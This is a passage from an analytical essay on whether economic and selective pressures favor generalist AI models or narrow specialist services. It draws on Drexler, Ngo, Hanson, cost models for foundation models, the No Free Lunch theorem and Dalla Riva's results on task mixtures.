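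Richard Ngo argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that many tasks don't split cleanly into separate services. His example was the essay itself. He had formed an overall impression of Drexler's ideas from conversations and reading, and he kept revising it as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could hold that understanding while another wrote the sentences. He also pointed out that people use the same faculties for most of what they do, so one system with those faculties may be more efficient than many services with their own copies.

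Ngo objected only to modules whose jobs and connections people have to specify, or even understand, because nobody knows how the best cognitive structures work. Standard mixture-of-experts models are a good example of the modularity he allowed. The division of work among their experts emerges from training, and researchers still struggle to describe what most experts do. EMO is a partial exception, since its developers got experts to group by subject with a small loss in quality. Teams of agents only sometimes fit his argument about splitting tasks. They did far worse than a single agent at crafting items in Minecraft, but far better at financial analysis.

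Hanson thinks the critics are repeating the mistake of Marx and Engels, who expected capitalism to end with a few giant firms. Most scholars now doubt that even unregulated firms would grow that large. A firm has good reason to make something itself if the work needs close coordination with its main decisions, or if a useful contract would be hard to write. Otherwise it usually does better to buy it. Hanson adds that many kinds of systems have become more integrated or less integrated over history, and that these shifts are weak evidence of any lasting trend.

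The make-or-buy rule explains much of what companies do with models. Sorting an invoice is easy to specify and needs little context, so an agent can hand it to a small specialist. Deciding whether to search the web may depend on the whole conversation, and DeepSeek keeps that job inside its large model. The comparison with firms works less well for the costs of size, because a growing firm usually needs more managers, while larger translation networks had less interference than small ones. Hanson's point about history also applies to both sides. Within a few years, engineers went from 204 translation networks to one and later made small specialists out of general models, so neither step is much of a guide to the next century.

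Drexler later clarified his claim in *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, where he calls his model "additive rather than subtractive" and writes that it anticipates a world where dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge fairly easily. The existence of broad agents therefore doesn't refute the model. A better test would be how much valuable work goes to separate services, but nobody seems to have good figures on that.

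### One large cost and many small ones

Drexler suggested that developers could fine-tune an existing service for a similar task, but he said little about what would happen if almost every service could start from the same model. About four years later, a sympathetic reader worked through that case with deliberately simple numbers. In the example, developers can either build a separate system for each task, at $1 trillion each, or spend $999 billion on a foundation model and then $1 billion to adapt it to each task.

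| Number of tasks | Separate systems | Shared foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2 | $2 trillion | $1.001 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

For 100 tasks, the shared model would cost $999 billion plus $1 billion per task, or about $1.1 trillion in total, which is roughly 1/91 of the cost of separate systems. It would also make automation more sudden. With separate systems, companies would automate the most profitable tasks first and add others over decades. With a foundation model, they could go quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost everything. Only a few firms could afford to build one, so most AI systems would be built on a few models and might inherit the same flaws.

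The result depends heavily on what a separate system costs. If the foundation model costs F, each adaptation costs a, and each separate system costs c, sharing becomes cheaper when the number of tasks exceeds

F / (c − a)

In the example this is 1, so sharing saves money from the second task onward. If a separate system cost only $20 billion, sharing wouldn't save money until there were 53 tasks, and if it cost less than $1 billion, sharing would never save money. This may be why chess and hurricane forecasting still have independent specialists. Their networks have fewer than 250 million parameters each, and they would gain little from a language model.

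Companies that share the cost of training a foundation model may still run smaller versions of it. A broad model costs more to run, so after fine-tuning it, a company has a reason to compress it as far as the task allows. A model doing a chief executive's job may need very general abilities, which leaves little to remove. A translation model can be much smaller, as Hunyuan-MT is.

Running costs matter more over time, because developers pay for training once but users pay for every request. Drexler also expected services to become narrower. He thought optimizing a translation service for both quality and efficiency would focus its computation entirely on translation, and he welcomed this as a way to keep powerful systems safe. The pressure he describes closely resembles the one in Bostrom's outsourcing scenario, except that a translation service presumably loses nothing of value when engineers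 narrow it.

### The "No Free Lunch" theorem

In February 2026, Goldfeder and colleagues, including the deep learning researcher Yann LeCun, made a more general case for specialization. They argue that a generalist organism has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any of them, and that markets eliminate firms that perform too poorly. Similarly, they expect people to choose AI systems that suit the task better over ones that are too expensive or inaccurate.

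The mathematical support for the specialist argument is the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, it means that no method of learning or search beats any other on average across all possible problems. Suppose a program sees three lit bulbs in a row and has to guess whether the fourth is lit. One method expects the pattern to continue and another expects it to break. Half of all possible rows that start with three lit bulbs have a lit fourth bulb, so both methods are right half the time.

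This average counts every possible problem equally, and almost all of them have no pattern to learn. There are 2^1000 ways to label 1,000 photographs as "cat" or "not cat". Computer programs shorter than 100 bits can produce fewer than 2^100 of these labelings, which is less than one in 2^900 of the total. Nearly all the others look like coin tosses, and nobody needs a system that learns them. The tasks people pay for, such as translation and weather forecasting, come from one physical world and have far more structure. The theorem therefore allows a generalist to do well on every task people care about, as long as it does badly on some of the useless ones.

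The theorem doesn't favor specialists either. A protein specialist beats a generalist only if its design suits proteins better. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves write that better performance requires assumptions about the type of problem. But that type can be broad. The theorem doesn't rule out a system that suits both proteins and DNA, and AlphaFold 3 handles both.

Their argument from finite resources is stronger. They point out that if a system spreads its energy over infinitely many tasks, the amount for each approaches zero. Real systems have a finite list of tasks, but the list can still be too long for a small network. How large a network needs to be depends largely on how far the tasks can use the same parameters. If four languages had nothing in common, a network would need about four times as many parameters to handle all of them without losing quality. Longpre and colleagues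 calculated that it needs only 1.4 times as many. Breadth therefore does require a larger network, but the increase is much smaller than it would be if the languages shared nothing.

Goldfeder and colleagues also allow an exception that makes their claim hard to test. They expect a system that folds both proteins and laundry to lose to a protein specialist unless it "internally recovers specialization", for example by routing tasks to different parts of itself. Almost any successful generalist could qualify, so its success wouldn't count against their claim.

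Goldfeder and colleagues report an objection from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who thinks they confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis argues that the human brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. They reply that under real limits on time, memory and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They are right that these limits matter in a competition, since employers need people who can learn a job in a reasonable time. But they again measure people against all possible problems, while employers care about a much smaller set.

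### A theorem that favors generalists

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, proves a result that points the other way. He divides the lowest prediction loss a model can reach into two parts:

loss = unavoidable uncertainty + excess

Some of a model's prediction error would remain even if the model could identify the situation exactly. The rest comes from treating two situations as the same when they call for different predictions.

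Suppose a hospital wants a model to sort letters by department and to complete prescriptions. Two heart drugs, A and B, are equally common. The model doesn't need to distinguish them to sort letters, because both belong to cardiology. In prescriptions, the next word is "daily" 90 percent of the time for drug A and 10 percent of the time for drug B, and otherwise it is "weekly". A model that distinguishes the drugs has an average loss of 0.325. A model that can't distinguish them has to give each word a probability of one half, so its average loss is 0.693, which is 0.368 higher.

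A sorting specialist can ignore the difference between the drugs without doing any worse at sorting, but it has this excess on prescriptions. A generalist that distinguishes the drugs has no excess on either task. Dalla Riva proves more generally that a model with no excess on an even mixture of tasks has none on any of them, so it matches every specialist at that specialist's task. In essence, the excess on the mixture is the average of the excesses on the separate tasks, and since none of these can be negative, the average is zero only if they are all zero.

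A real model may not have enough capacity to eliminate the excess. Dalla Riva shows that some excess always remains if no model of a given design can make all the distinctions its tasks require. The theorem also doesn't account for the resources needed to run the model, and the generalist has to retain a difference that the sorting specialist can discard.

Another of his results helps show when this matters. He adds a penalty for complexity with a weight of β, and finds that a model should distinguish two situations only if

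average gain in prediction > β × h

Here h measures how evenly the cases divide between the two situations, and it is 0.693 for two equally common drugs. If β is 0.1, the gain has to be more than 0.069. A prescription specialist gains 0.368 by distinguishing the drugs, so it should distinguish them. If prescriptions are one of five equally common tasks, and the other four ignore the difference, a generalist's average gain is 0.074, which is barely enough. With six tasks it falls to 0.061, and the generalist should treat the drugs as the same. A generalist under pressure to stay simple therefore loses distinctions that matter for only a few of its tasks, and specialists keep an advantage on those tasks. Dalla Riva offers the penalty as a model of such pressure and doesn't claim that real training works exactly this way.

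Neither theorem shows which kind of system wins when capacity costs money. "No Free Lunch" mostly covers problems that don't arise in practice, and the generalist theorem covers models with all the capacity they need. Real competition falls between these cases, so determining its outcome requires measurements like those for translation.

### From a market in models to selection among minds

Even a clear result for current models would do little to support a claim about centuries of selection. According to Dalla Riva, families of models would evolve in the biological sense if new models inherited a lot from earlier ones (for example, through parameters or training data), if they varied, and if developers built on the successful ones more often. His results on populations also assume that a model's success doesn't depend on which other models exist, and that tasks stay about the same over the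 period in question. He thinks these assumptions fit small laboratory populations better than commercial markets.

One experiment tested a population of tiny models. Each model had a heritable setting for how much of its training code contained brackets, and models that were better at telling valid code from scrambled code tended to have more descendants. Over 25 generations, the average setting rose from 0.47 to 0.89. Selection can evidently act on trained models, at least when a researcher keeps the test the same.

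Developers and buyers select among systems in the commercial market. Drexler describes training algorithms as competing for developers' approval, which depends on novelty and promise as well as current performance. Buyers may prefer one assistant to twelve because one is easier to use. This preference helps broad products, but a broad product can consist of separate models behind one interface. Human selection therefore doesn't consistently favor either integration or specialization. People who value whole minds could also choose to pay more for them.

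People may not always do the selecting, though. Ngo expects strong pressure to remove people from decisions they can no longer improve, for example when a chief executive's AI advisers are better at strategy. If AI systems did most of the buying, ease of use for people would matter less, and price might matter more. Ngo also expects unified agents to eventually overtake collections of services, partly because the agents would put more effort into improving themselves, but nothing in the record so far tests this prediction.

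The record is also very short. Farming took thousands of years to displace foraging, while the contest between translation specialists and broader models has lasted less than a decade. Nearly all the systems are neural networks that learn from gradients, and some studies even use the same model family. Qwen3 models appear both in the tool-selection study and in studies of whether experts specialize. Goldfeder and colleagues worry that shared tools and benchmarks have kept researchers working on one family of designs that may not be the best. A different design could make it easier to separate a system's parts, or easier to build a broad one. The record's shortness favors neither side, but it is a good reason to be cautious about any trend.

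Generalist systems have an advantage when tasks change. A specialist system that takes four years to recover its cost is a bad investment for a company whose task changes every two years. Goldfeder and colleagues partly agree, since they want to judge AI by how quickly it learns new tasks instead of by a fixed list of skills.

However, changing tasks don't require every system to be a generalist. In Drexler's model, a development service could build a new specialist whenever a task changed. If this took few enough resources, generalists might survive mainly as builders of specialists and do little of the ordinary work.

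On balance, cheap copying probably favors specialization for work that comes in bulk. It does remove one reason people specialize, which is that skills take years to learn and can't be copied from one person to another. Few people train as both surgeons and accountants, but a company can train a broad model once and copy it a million times. It can copy a specialist just as easily, however. Drexler notes that when many copies share the cost of training, the training cost per copy falls in proportion to their number. With enough copies, nearly all the remaining cost is in running them, which favors the smaller system.

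Storage also makes extinction less final. Spiegelman's RNA could not recover the bases it had lost, but a company can store a generalist's parameters and run the model again decades later. Digital minds could come back the same way if someone had kept the files and was willing to pay for the hardware.
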